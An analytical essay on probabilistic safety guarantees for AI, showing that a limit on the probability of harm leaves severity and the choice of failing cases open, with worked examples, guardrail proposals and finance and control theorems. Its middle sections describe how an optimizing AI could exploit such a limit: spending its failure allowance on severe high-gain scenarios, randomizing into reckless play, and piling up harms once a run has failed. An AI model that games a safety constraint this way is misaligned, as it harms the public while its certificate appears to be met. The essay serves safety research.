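# The severity and selection of harms within a permitted failure probability

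## What a limit on the probability of harm leaves open

In AI safety, a probabilistic safety guarantee is a statement that an AI system will cause harm with at most some small probability, usually written ε. Regulators already hold aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices to strict certification. Several research groups want comparable figures for advanced AI, backed by a mathematical argument rather than a record of passed tests. Unlike tests, a proof also covers failures that nobody thought to look for, at least if its assumptions about the world are right.

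A guarantee that the probability of harm is at most ε doesn't limit how severe the harm is or specify which situations it occurs in. For example, two systems can have the same guarantee even if one's rare failures break someone's wrist and the other's destroy a city.

### The guarantee and its parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a broad account of the idea, describing a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs change the world, including the uncertainty about those changes. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit.

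For an AI that runs a chemical plant, the world model assigns a probability to each of many scenarios, such as a valve sticking, a night operator misreading a dial, or nothing happening. The specification marks some of these scenarios as violations. Together, these form the harm event, which either happens or does not. The verifier must show that the probabilities of the marked scenarios add up to no more than ε.

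The certificate can also be stronger or weaker than a bound on the probability of failure. The strongest form is a proof that violations never occur, and a weaker one is an estimate that converges on an upper bound as the verifier gets more computing power. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and level 10 adds only that the proof is short enough for people to read and check. The probability bound is therefore close to the best that the programme hopes to achieve.

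In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that nobody knows the correct world model. Their system keeps many candidate theories of the world, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities as data come in, which makes it Bayesian. When an agent proposes an action, a filter called a "guardrail" calculates the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible and takes the highest figure. If that figure is above a threshold C, the filter blocks the action. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. Anyone who heeds the most worried member will not underestimate the danger. They prove that, with high probability, the true chance of harm never exceeds the filter's figure, provided that the correct theory was among the candidates from the start and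 that the filter consults enough of them.

They also tried the filter on a toy problem, a gambling machine with ten levers of unknown payoff. A payoff above a certain level blows up the machine and ends the game, and every explosion counts the same. The set-up imitates a business in which profit and safety conflict.

### Severity in the two proposals

Bengio and colleagues represent harm as a variable H that equals 1 or 0, so their mathematics doesn't include severity. Other researchers have proposed ways to quantify harm, and Bengio and colleagues are "agnostic" about which definition is used, as long as it classifies each outcome as harmful or not. A user could set H = 1 for any injury, or only for disasters with a thousand deaths. Under any definition, the filter treats all outcomes with H = 1 alike.

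Dalrymple and colleagues take more account of severity. They point out that quantitative safety assessments would let a society set limits on the yearly frequency of adverse events of given magnitudes, called a societal risk curve. Their formal definition lets the specification return any number from 0 to 1, with bounded reward functions as a special case, so a graded measure of harm would fit. They rule out an unbounded measure because a system should be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the pressure to optimize further stops. An appendix sketches a definition of harm that gives outcomes a score between 0 and 1 but still classifies each event only as harmful or not. An event is harmful if it leads to an outcome below some default score when an alternative would have led to a better one.

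So the framework can hold severity. The level 9 guarantee, a bound on the probability of violation, drops it.

Later work has mostly kept the same form. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability as a research direction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI, which would reject another AI's planned action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. For software agents now in use, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives a method for computing an upper bound on the probability that an agent breaks a policy, such as a rule about personal data, when the detectors used have uncertain outputs.

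*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) states its guarantee in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for an event of probability p. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event H by a set amount or more, compared with staying silent. This limits the relative increase in the odds of H. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.1 allows an increase of up to about 10 per cent, whether H is a minor injury or a massacre.

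*SAGE* (2026), a guardrail design for generative AI, is an exception. It scores each request on severity and other factors, and evaluates each possible response by its expected loss under the most pessimistic plausible probability assessment. The loss ranges from 0 to 1.

### Four quantities

To make the gap exact, let H be the event that harm occurs, and let S be the severity of harm in a scenario, measured on a stated scale such as the number of deaths, with S = 0 when no harm occurs.

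A chance constraint is the condition that the harm event have probability at most ε:

$$P(H) \le \varepsilon.$$

The term comes from optimization, and the idea reached machine learning before the current proposals. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1959 paper by Charnes and Cooper for the term and sets a similar condition, that a learning algorithm may return a badly behaved solution with probability at most δ. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm adjusts insulin doses for a simulated diabetic. The condition limits the chance that the algorithm picks a treatment that makes dangerously low blood sugar more common, but it doesn't limit how much more common it becomes when that happens.

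The value at risk, or VaR, is the smallest loss that outcomes exceed with probability no greater than ε:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(S) = \min\{z : P(S > z) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

This number is well known in finance as value-at-risk (VaR). *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains that a limit on VaR is a chance constraint, because requiring VaR to be at most z is the same as requiring P(S > z) ≤ ε, where 1 − ε is the paper's confidence level. If harm means any loss above zero, the AI guarantee holds exactly when the VaR is zero.

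Expected harm is severity averaged over all scenarios, including the many in which nothing happens:

$$E[S] = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, S(\omega).$$

The conditional value at risk, CVaR, also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of scenarios:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(S) = \min_{c}\left\{ c + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\, E[\max(S-c,\,0)] \right\}.$$

The formula averages the losses in the worst fraction of cases. With six equally likely scenarios, the CVaR for the worst third is the average of the two largest losses. For the worst five-twelfths, or two and a half scenarios, it is a weighted average of the three largest losses, in which the third-largest gets half the weight of each of the others.

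When a chance constraint holds, every harmful scenario lies inside the worst fraction ε, so CVaR at that level equals E[S]/ε. The VaR is zero however severe those scenarios are. Sarykalin and colleagues note that a portfolio's largest loss can grow a great deal without changing its VaR. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, likewise concludes that, for automated decisions in general, a VaR certificate limits how often failures occur but gives no information about their severity, for which he uses CVaR.

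One argument for leaving severity out is that the size of a very rare disaster is hard to estimate, so a measure that ignores it is statistically more stable. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can be badly misleading when the model of extreme losses is poor. They also observe that a trader may well prefer VaR because he does not pay for extreme losses, while the firm's owner, who does, will probably prefer CVaR. With AI, the public is in the owner's position because it would bear the extreme losses.

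### What ε permits

Expected harm splits into two factors, the probability of harm and the average severity when harm occurs:

$$E[S] = P(H) \times E[S \mid H].$$

A chance constraint limits the first factor and leaves the second alone. If severity has no ceiling, then neither has expected harm, for any positive ε: whatever level of expected harm somebody names, a disaster large enough will reach it at probability ε. If no scenario is worse than some maximum M, the average severity cannot be worse than M either, and

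$$E[S] \le \varepsilon M.$$

Suppose a guarantee allows a one-in-a-million chance of harm per year, and the worst case is the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The permitted expected toll, εM, is then 8,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. A system whose only failure is human extinction meets the guarantee if that failure has a one-in-a-million chance per year, and so does a system whose only failure kills one person with the same probability. Their expected tolls are 8,000 deaths and one millionth of a death per year, which differ by a factor of 8 billion under an identical certificate. To reduce the permitted toll to one expected death a year by lowering ε alone, the verifier would have to certify a probability of about one in 8 billion.

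With a severity scale that stops at 1, like those of Dalrymple and colleagues and *SAGE*, M is 1 and the limit is ε. How much harm that limit allows still depends on what a severity of 1 stands for. If it stands for 8 billion deaths and the scale is proportional, one millionth of a unit is again 8,000 deaths. If the scale levels off early, so that everything beyond a thousand deaths scores 1, it no longer distinguishes a thousand deaths from 8 billion.

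Defining harm more narrowly helps somewhat. If H includes only catastrophes that kill at least a million people, a certified failure belongs to a known class. But severity within that class can still vary 8,000-fold, and the probability of smaller harms is no longer limited.

### A filter that ranks actions backwards

A limit applied to each action separately also ignores how severe the harm would be. For example, a filter with a threshold of one in a million would allow an action with a one-in-two-million chance of killing a million people, but block an action whose only risk is a one-in-500,000 chance of breaking someone's wrist.

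The expected harm is half a life for the first action and two millionths of a broken wrist for the second. Hardly anyone would rank them as the filter does. Better estimates would not help, because both probabilities in the example are exactly right. The threshold compares only probabilities, and here the more severe harm is the less likely one.

Repetition makes this worse. An agent that takes a thousand actions of the first kind puts 500 lives at stake in expectation without tripping the filter. The probability of harm also builds up quickly, as Bengio and colleagues note of their gambling experiment, where a 10 per cent chance of an explosion at each of 25 steps gives about a 93 per cent chance of at least one. At one in a million per action, a million independent actions bring at least one harm with a probability of about 63 per cent. It therefore matters a good deal whether ε limits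 the probability per action or per year. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the guarantees from the run-time monitors that now best combine practicality and demonstrated benefit cover only one step or a short stretch of steps. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses the build-up with a second threshold for the residual risk of the whole deployment, but this threshold also applies to the log-odds of a single event H.

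### Which cases fail

The other thing a probability limit leaves open is where the failures fall. Divide the situations an AI meets into groups g. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

$$P(H) = \sum_{g} P(g)\, P(H \mid g).$$

The overall failure rate is 1 per cent if every group fails 1 per cent of the time. It is also 1 per cent if one group, making up 1 per cent of the cases, fails every time and the others never fail. More generally, under an overall limit ε, a group that makes up a share w of the cases can fail at any rate up to ε/w, and if w is ε or less, it can fail every time.

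Statisticians distinguish marginal guarantees, which hold on average over all cases, from conditional guarantees, which hold for each case given what the system can observe about it. Simeone describes the marginal kind as weaker. It is also easier to obtain, because a technique called conformal prediction provides it from data, without any knowledge of how the environment works.

Averages like this can hide errors in ordinary software too. Thomas and colleagues ran three standard prediction methods on the records of 43,303 university students and found that all three tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's, errors that partly cancel in the overall average. They then added a constraint on the gap between the errors for men and women, which kept it within 0.05 grade points with a probability of roughly 95 per cent. The same approach works for other groups, but only if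 someone thinks to specify them.

On this count the filter of Bengio and colleagues does better than a single overall figure, since it computes a probability of harm for each action in its context. But the guarantee is conditional only on what the context contains. And one of their own results shows how a good average can mislead. When they set the filter to consult few theories, its figure was still at or above the true probability of harm in a high share of cases. For actions with a true harm probability of one half, though, the figure was usually too low. The good record came from the less dangerous actions. (At those settings their theorem gives no useful bound, so the result does not contradict it.)

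Interception rates also don't measure the severity of the harms that get through. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports enforcement systems that stop up to 94 per cent of individually unsafe actions, but the other 6 per cent could be misfiled documents or emptied bank accounts.

The two omissions interact when failure is worse in some cases than in others. Suppose an AI controls a northern city's electricity supply and may fail in 1 per cent of the hours in a year, or about 88 hours. If those hours are scattered at random, most of them are a nuisance that leaves shops dark and spoils some frozen food. But the same number of hours concentrated in the coldest nights of January will kill people. Both patterns satisfy the limit, and which one occurs depends on how the failing hours are chosen.

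## How an optimizer chooses which scenarios fail

The AI's decisions usually affect when the city's electricity supply fails, so the hours of failure are not random. Spare generating capacity costs most on the coldest nights, when demand is high and fuel is expensive. An AI that minimizes cost subject to the 1 per cent limit will save the most by going without spare capacity on those nights.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A chance constraint allows some policies and forbids others, and the optimizer picks the allowed policy with the highest expected reward. A short calculation identifies the scenarios that fail under that policy.

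### The ranking rule

Suppose the AI can tell several scenarios apart before it acts. In each one it can take precautions, and then no harm occurs, or skip them, and then harm is certain. Scenario i has probability p_i. Skipping the precautions there brings an extra reward g_i, the conditional gain, which might be fuel, time or money saved. Let x_i be the share of occasions, between 0 and 1, on which the AI lets scenario i fail. The optimizer has to solve

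$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i p_i\, g_i\, x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\, x_i \le \varepsilon.$$

Letting scenario i fail every time uses p_i of the allowance and adds p_i g_i to the expected reward, so the reward per unit of allowance is g_i, regardless of p_i. The best plan is therefore to allocate the allowance to scenarios in descending order of conditional gain until it runs out or no positive gains remain. Any other plan gives a lower expected reward. For example, if a scenario with a gain of 3 fails while the AI protects one with a gain of 5, moving a small probability δ of failure from the first to the second raises the expected reward by 2δ without changing the probability of harm.

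Severity appears in neither the reward nor the constraint, so it can't affect the order in which the optimizer selects scenarios to fail. It would affect the order if the reward included the cost of the harm, as it does for a company that pays full compensation for its accidents. The conditional gain would then be what remained after compensation. The rule also assumes that the AI is indifferent to harm, since an AI that preferred some harms to others would order the scenarios differently. A continuous form of the rule holds for an investor, whose losses can take any value.

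The constraint works like a fixed penalty for failure. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, study controllers that steer a machine or process through random disturbances, with a limit on the probability that a run ever leaves a safe region. They replace the limit with a fixed bonus, λ, for each run that stays safe, and search for the smallest bonus at which runs stay safe often enough. Under the ranking rule, a scenario fails when its gain exceeds λ, and λ is the same however severe the harm. Schmid and colleagues call the resulting policies "controversial" for many applications, because when every safe action scores poorly on the controller's objective, the optimal policy may favour actions that are likely to violate safety.

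### An example with three scenarios

| Scenario | Probability | Conditional gain | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9% | 5 | 10 |
| C | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 |

With ε at 1 per cent, the optimizer lets C fail, then B, which together use exactly the whole allowance. Any λ between 1 and 5 gives this result. The expected gain is 0.009 × 5 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.145, and the expected harm is 0.009 × 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.09. If the same 1 per cent went to A instead, A would fail half the time, and the expected gain and expected harm would both be 0.01. Both plans meet the limit, but the optimizer's plan has about a thousand times as much expected harm.

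Scenario C takes up a tenth of the allowance and causes 99 per cent of the expected harm. If the regulator lowers ε from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the optimizer starts protecting B but still lets C fail every time, so expected harm falls only from 10.09 to 10. This happens because an optimizer gives up its least profitable failures first, and in this example those are also the least harmful. The AI has to protect C some of the time only when ε drops below 0.1 per cent, and expected harm then falls in proportion to ε.

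If the permitted 1 per cent of failures fell at random across the 3 per cent of cases in which harm is possible, each scenario would fail a third of the time, and the expected harm would be 3.37. The selection factor is the expected harm when the permitted failures are the worst available, divided by the expected harm when they fall at random. It is about 3 here and about 30 at the stricter limit of 0.1 per cent. It cannot exceed the total probability of the scenarios that could fail, divided by the permitted failure probability ε. The selection factor can therefore be largest when the limit is strict and the system could fail in many cases, even though a stricter limit permits less total harm.

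These results depend on the AI recognizing the scenarios in time. Suppose its sensors can't distinguish A from C, so the two act as a single scenario with a probability of 2.1 per cent, an average gain of 5.7 and an average severity of 477. The combined scenario still ranks above B, so the AI uses the whole allowance on it, but the expected harm is only 4.8. Sensors that could distinguish A from C would more than double that harm under the same limit.

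### When selection makes harm worse

The example has its gains and severities in the same order, which isn't a law of nature. Let T be the total probability of the scenarios that could fail, and S̄ their average severity, weighted by probability. When the optimizer uses its whole allowance, the expected harm is

$$E[S] = \varepsilon\,\bar S + T\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, S).$$

The term εS̄ is the harm that random failures would do. The covariance is taken over the scenarios that could fail, and it is positive when those that do fail are worse than average. The optimizer picks failures by gain, so they are worse than random ones on average only where gain and severity rise together.

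When the failures that bring the largest gains do the least harm, selection lowers the expected harm. If the gains in the table are swapped, so that A has a gain of 100 and C a gain of 1, the optimizer uses the whole 1 per cent on A, and the expected harm is 0.01, against 3.37 for random failures. A warehouse robot could easily be in this position. Handling boxes roughly saves it time all day and dents some cardboard, while running into a worker stops the line and loses the afternoon's output. A robot that maximized throughput would therefore use its failure allowance on rough handling.

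The gain from allowing a failure tends to rise with its severity when both grow with what is at stake. Shutting down a large reactor because of a doubtful reading loses more production than shutting down a small one, but the large reactor does more damage if the reading was right and it keeps running. Precautions against bigger hazards also often cost more. The pattern doesn't hold when a severe failure also destroys the reward, as when a delivery drone crashes and makes no more deliveries that day.

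Because the probability cancels, the rule selects scenarios with high gain, whether or not they are rare. But gain often rises with rarity, because many precautions cost money all the time, not only when the danger appears. Suppose two backup systems each cost 1,000 a year, one against an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 and the other against an accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Dropping either saves 1,000, but the saving per unit of allowance is 100,000 for the more common accident and 10 million for the rarer one. An optimizer would therefore drop the protection against the rarer accident first, which is sensible if the two are about equally bad but dangerous if the rarer one is a thousand times worse. Precautions taken only when the danger arises, such as braking for a pedestrian, don't have this effect.

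Designers can't count on seeing the connection between an objective and a harm in advance. Thomas and colleagues point out that an algorithm may regularly do harm without being instructed to, if its objective happens to correlate with the harm. In 10,000 trials with artificial data, they fitted a straight line to the records of 1,000 job applicants, half from each of two groups, to predict aptitude from résumé quality. The fitting procedure wasn't given the applicants' groups, but on average the lines still overrated one group relative to the other by 0.67 points, on a scale where most applicants lay between −3 and 3.

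None of the usual explanations applied. The groups were equal in size, the data had no bias, a straight line was the right model, and more data would not have helped. The cause was the objective. The most accurate line overall tends to overrate people of low aptitude and underrate people of high aptitude, and one group contained more people of low aptitude. The example concerns unfair predictions, not disasters, but if the cause of such a correlation is hard to find in a straight line through two variables, a designer could also miss one in a power grid.

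### Harm after the first failure

So far each scenario has contained at most one harm. A guarantee for a whole run usually limits the probability that harm occurs at least once, so further harm in a run that has already failed does not increase that probability.

Schmid and colleagues' controller carries one extra bit of memory, which starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the run first leaves the safe region. The bonus λ depends only on that bit and disappears after the first failure, so from then on the optimal controller only minimizes cost. Before the failure, a harmful action must bring a gain larger than λ to be worth taking, but afterwards any gain above zero is enough.

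An AI might run a chemical plant under a 1 per cent limit on the probability of a toxic leak during a production run. One policy causes a single leak in 1 per cent of runs. Another causes ten leaks in those same runs, because it stops paying for careful disposal after the first one. Both have a failure probability of 1 per cent, although the expected number of leaks per run is 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If the second policy's leaks were spread out so that no run had more than one, 10 per cent of runs would have a leak, which would break the limit. The constraint therefore favours concentrating harms in runs that have already failed.

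This can't happen where the first failure ends the run, as when a quadcopter crashes. Engineers can sometimes get the same effect by shutting the system down after any violation, but shutting down an aircraft in flight or a hospital's power supply is itself dangerous. They can also limit the probability of being unsafe at each time step. A run that stays unsafe then uses up more of the allowance at every step, though two harms within one step still count as one. Schmid and colleagues describe such stepwise limits as popular for tasks with no fixed end, because the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions. For tasks that do end, they consider a limit on the whole run generally more meaningful, but that kind of limit counts repeated failures in a run as one.

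### Gambling with the allowance

The ranking rule might seem harmless in a world that contains no lucrative accidents. But a policy can create its own. Suppose a safe policy earns 10 per run and never does harm, while a reckless policy earns 1,000,000 per run and always does. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the reckless policy on its own is far over the limit. The AI can, however, draw a random number before each run and play recklessly once in 10,000 runs. The probability of harm is then exactly ε, and the expected reward is

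$$0.9999 \times 10 + 0.0001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 110.$$

Reckless play accounts for 100 of the 110, or 91 per cent. In the ranking rule's terms, the random draw creates a scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a conditional gain of 999,990.

Capping the reward removes most of this incentive. If no run can earn more than 1,000, reckless play contributes only 0.1 of an expected reward of about 10.1, or about 1 per cent. An exact optimizer would still gamble, since 1,000 is more than 10, and would still do harm with probability ε. Removing the incentive altogether would require lowering the cap to 10. But with a cap of 1,000, a small penalty, or training that stops slightly short of the optimum, could prevent gambling. Without a cap, an AI that never gambled would forgo an elevenfold increase in expected reward. More generally, reckless play supplies half the expected reward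 when it earns about 1/ε times as much as safe play, which here means a reward of about 100,000, so the cap needs to be well below that.

Random choices of this kind are standard in the theory of constrained decisions. A Markov decision process models a system that moves between states at random, with odds that depend on the actions taken. In the constrained version, the policy must maximize one expected total while keeping others within limits. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies two theorems from Altman's 1999 work to such a problem. The first says that some randomized policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as any policy that uses the whole history. The second says that some optimal policy needs no more random choices than there are constraints. The three-scenario example has one constraint,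 so it needs at most one random choice, which is whether A fails. With ε at 1.5 per cent, B and C would fail every time, and the remaining 0.5 per cent would go to A, which would fail on a random quarter of occasions.

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to control problems with continuous states and actions. It handles chance constraints by assigning a cost of 1 to every run that fails and 0 to every other run, so that the expected cost equals the probability of failure. In the opening example, a driver must keep the chance of failure to at most 1 per cent. One route has a cost of 20 and fails 0.5 per cent of the time, and the other has a cost of 10 and fails 1.5 per cent of the time. Only the first route is allowed on its own, but a driver who chooses between them by flipping a fair coin has an average cost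 of 15 and fails exactly 1 per cent of the time.

With K constraints, an optimal policy needs to mix at most K + 1 deterministic ones. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) obtains the same bound for continuous-time processes. The bound holds because each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected cost and its K risks, and randomizing among policies reaches the points between them. With a single limit on harm, two policies are enough, typically one below the limit and one above it. Deterministic policies can miss some of the available trade-offs, so *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) uses randomized policies throughout.

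In a path-planning problem with a 2 per cent limit on the risk of hitting an obstacle, Ono and colleagues found that the best single plan had an expected length of 130.8 and a risk of 0.64 per cent. A shorter path of 98.7 exceeded the limit, with a risk of 2.28 per cent. Taking the shorter path 83 per cent of the time and the longer one otherwise cut the expected length to 104.2, at a risk of exactly 2 per cent. But in 200 further problems with randomly placed obstacles, randomizing helped in only 37, often marginally. It helps only when the trade-off between the objective and risk has gaps or bulges that a mixture can bridge. If the AI can trade a little more risk for a little more reward, with steadily diminishing returns, randomizing adds nothing. The gamble between 10 and 1,000,000 gains so much because the example has no options in between.

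Banning random choices would not be enough, because some events in the world are random too. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that may enter a cave tunnel with a 50 per cent chance of rocks. Rocks cause wheel damage of 10, and the limit on expected damage is 5. The rover first takes a sensor reading, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The expected damage is 8 if the reading indicates rocks and 2 if it indicates clear ground. The average is 5, so the rover can enter whatever the reading and still meet the limit. This policy is optimal because the tunnel offers a higher reward than a safer one. In half of all runs, the rover therefore accepts an expected damage of 8 when it could have taken the safer tunnel. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". Their limit applies to expected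 damage, but a limit on the probability of harm has the same weakness if it holds only on average from the start.

As a remedy, they require the limit to hold again after every observation, counting both the damage so far and the damage still expected. They prove that some optimal policy then needs no random choices. A similar rule for the probability of harm would stop the gamble above, because harm is certain once the draw favours reckless play. It would also stop the AI from deliberately sacrificing A, B or C, since it recognizes each of them before it acts. However, an observation may reveal that every available action carries a risk above ε, and then no policy can comply. The rule also ignores the severity of harm when risks remain below ε in every situation.

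### Why planners spend risk where it buys the most

Engineers who plan under chance constraints would recognize the ranking rule and see no fault in it. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates it with a racing car that must reach the goal as fast as possible with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a wall. A good driver keeps well away from the wall on the straight, where driving close saves no time, and cuts close at the corner, where it does, rather than keeping the same distance all the way round.

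They call this risk allocation. The planner splits the total limit Δ into a separate limit δ_i for each constraint, such as each wall at each moment, and chooses the split that gives the lowest cost, subject to

$$\sum_i \delta_i \le \Delta.$$

This is safe because the probability that at least one constraint fails is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. It is only slightly too cautious when failures are independent and rare. With Δ at 1 per cent, for example, the true probability of failure is about 0.99 per cent. The planner then has a limited amount of risk to allocate among the constraints, and spreading it evenly would be wasteful.

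The reasoning is sound as long as the failures are equally bad. In the car example, this means assuming that a crash at the corner is no worse than one on the straight. If there were a grandstand at the corner, the same plan would take less risk where nobody is standing and more beside the spectators. In some applications, the harms are close to equal. Ono and colleagues report in their 2016 paper that the operators of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity decided on course corrections before arrival by requiring a minimum probability of a successful landing, 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity. With no one aboard, a failed landing mostly means the loss of the mission, wherever the lander comes down.

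*Optimization under rare chance constraints* (2020) also gives the difficulty of estimating severity as a reason to limit only the probability of events such as blackouts and pandemics. But the optimizer needs to know only the gains from letting each scenario fail. If these gains rise with severity, it will pick the severe cases even when nobody, including the AI, can estimate how severe they are.

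In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, the control engineers Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) distinguish violations that can be undone from those that can't. If a building warms to 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C, the occupants are uncomfortable for a while, and trading some comfort for lower bills is reasonable. For an airline, they call it meaningless to trade safety against cost, since no one cares about the fuel saved by a flight that crashes. Yet the standard method counts that saving. In their simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely at least 60 per cent of the time while using little energy. Under the standard method, it sometimes gave up on the delivery, which used little energy, and took a long, safe route the rest of the time.

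The paper also gives a minimal example in which one action costs nothing and always fails, and the other costs 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25 per cent, the only optimal policy under the standard method is to choose between the two at random with equal odds. That policy is safe exactly 25 per cent of the time, although always taking the costlier action would raise this to 50 per cent.

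The proposed solution is to stop counting the costs of unsafe runs, so that failing no longer saves anything. In the delivery simulation, this lowered the average energy cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. The change removes the reward for failing, but it doesn't add a reason to be safer than required. In the two-action case, the policy with 50 per cent safety now only ties with the one that has 25 per cent. Because the costs of unsafe runs are ignored, a robot that stops in a corridor also counts the same as one that falls down the stairs.

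Planners can also set more than one limit. In the 2014 paper, Ono and colleagues plan a flight in a small automated aircraft from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, with a detour over a scenic area. The chance of missing a stage of the trip must be below 1 per cent, and the chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm must be below 0.0001 per cent, a limit 10,000 times stricter. Lowering the risk of entering the storm doesn't let the planner accept a higher risk of missing the scenic area, or the reverse. Within each limit, the planner still ranks possible failures by what it gains from allowing them. Under the stricter limit, clipping the edge of a no-fly zone counts as the same failure as flying into the storm.

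## Theorems about investors who must keep the probability of a loss below a limit

The ranking rule describes an AI that is indifferent to harm and faces scenarios that either fail completely or not at all. Investors, by contrast, bear their own losses, which can be of any size. Around 2000, when banks were adopting value-at-risk (VaR) limits, finance theorists proved that under such a limit even a careful investor does best to leave the worst cases unprotected.

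### Insurance and its price

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), study an investor who trades until a fixed date and wants the highest expected utility from the wealth W held on that date. Utility rises with wealth, but each extra pound adds less than the one before, which makes the investor averse to risk. A rule sets a floor F and requires that

$$P(W \ge F) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

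This is a chance constraint in which harm means ending below the floor. There is no limit when ε is 1, while an ε of zero requires the investor to end at or above the floor in every scenario, which is called portfolio insurance.

The market is complete, so an investor can buy a claim that pays 1 in any chosen scenario and nothing in the others. The price of a claim depends partly on how likely its scenario is. Dividing the price by that probability removes this effect and gives the state price, ξ. If a boom and a slump are equally likely, and the claims on them cost 0.40 and 0.55, their state prices are 0.80 and 1.10. Money in a slump costs more because it is scarcer then. An investor with no limit on the probability of a loss therefore plans to be richer where the state price is low and poorer where it is high.

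### Which scenarios go uninsured

Basak and Shapiro prove that the limit divides the scenarios into three groups by state price. Where the price is low, the investor would end above the floor anyway and behaves as before, though with slightly less money. Where it is intermediate, the investor buys just enough insurance to end exactly at the floor. Where it is highest, the investor buys no insurance, and these scenarios have a total probability of exactly ε. In symbols,

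$$W(\xi)=\begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi<\underline{\xi}\\ F & \text{if } \underline{\xi}\le\xi<\bar{\xi}\\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi\ge\bar{\xi}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } P(\xi>\bar{\xi})=\varepsilon.$$

Here I is the inverse of marginal utility, and y is a constant that makes the whole plan cost exactly what the investor has. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, I(yξ) is 1/(yξ).

Like the control engineers' method, the proof replaces the limit with a fixed bonus for each scenario in which wealth reaches the floor, then solves each scenario separately. The gain from letting a scenario fail is the value of the money saved on insurance minus the utility lost by being poorer in that scenario. As the state price rises, this gain grows at the rate y(F − W), which is positive whenever wealth W would be below the floor F. The gain is therefore largest in the most expensive scenarios,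 so by the ranking rule the investor lets those fail.

The cut-off price depends only on ε and on how state prices are distributed. Investors with different wealth or risk aversion would therefore leave exactly the same scenarios uninsured, although they would lose different amounts in those scenarios. Basak and Shapiro call this result "somewhat surprising". It holds for any risk-averse investor whose utility depends only on wealth, as long as the limit is strict enough to change the investor's plans.

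In the example used for several of their charts, the investor has logarithmic utility and starts with wealth of 1, the floor is 0.9, the date is a year away and ε is 1 per cent. The uninsured scenarios are those with a state price above 2.23. The investor ends with 0.90 just below that price and 0.40 just above it, with no outcomes in between. The result is the same as holding a fully insured portfolio and selling options that pay out only in the worst scenarios, so the investor is in effect selling disaster insurance.

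### How much larger the losses are

Their second result concerns the size of large losses, measured from the level to which wealth drops at the cut-off (0.40 in the example). They assume that the interest rate, the reward for bearing risk and the investor's relative risk aversion are constant. Under these assumptions, the expected size of these losses is at least as high as with no limit. This holds for both the plain average and the present value, which weights each loss by its state price.

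The increase is small, however. In the cases calculated, losses in the uninsured scenarios are between 101 and 110 per cent of what the same investor would lose there without a limit. The investor would have been poor in the worst scenarios anyway, but the limit leaves them with even less money there because they have to pay for insurance in the intermediate scenarios. In the example, this reduces their wealth by about 11 per cent in every uninsured scenario.

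The limit does greatly reduce average harm. Without it, the investor in the example ends below the floor 28 per cent of the time. The average shortfall, meaning the amount by which wealth misses the floor, counted as zero in scenarios where it doesn't, is 0.051 without the limit and 0.0055 with it. But the limit worsens the extreme losses that many regulators adopted VaR to control. Basak and Shapiro suggest that this might help to explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, though a theorem about ideal investors can't establish what real banks did.

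The limit also encourages an investor to gamble before the final date if they have done badly but could still reach the floor. Halfway through the year in the example, under the formula, such an investor puts up to about 75 per cent more into shares than an investor with no limit would. This happens only after a very bad first half-year, which has a probability of less than 1 per cent. The extra risk-taking stops once the investor has almost no chance of reaching the floor.

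### A cap on the present value of losses

Basak and Shapiro propose a different rule, which limits the size of losses as well as their probability:

$$E[\xi\,\max(F-W,\,0)] \le L.$$

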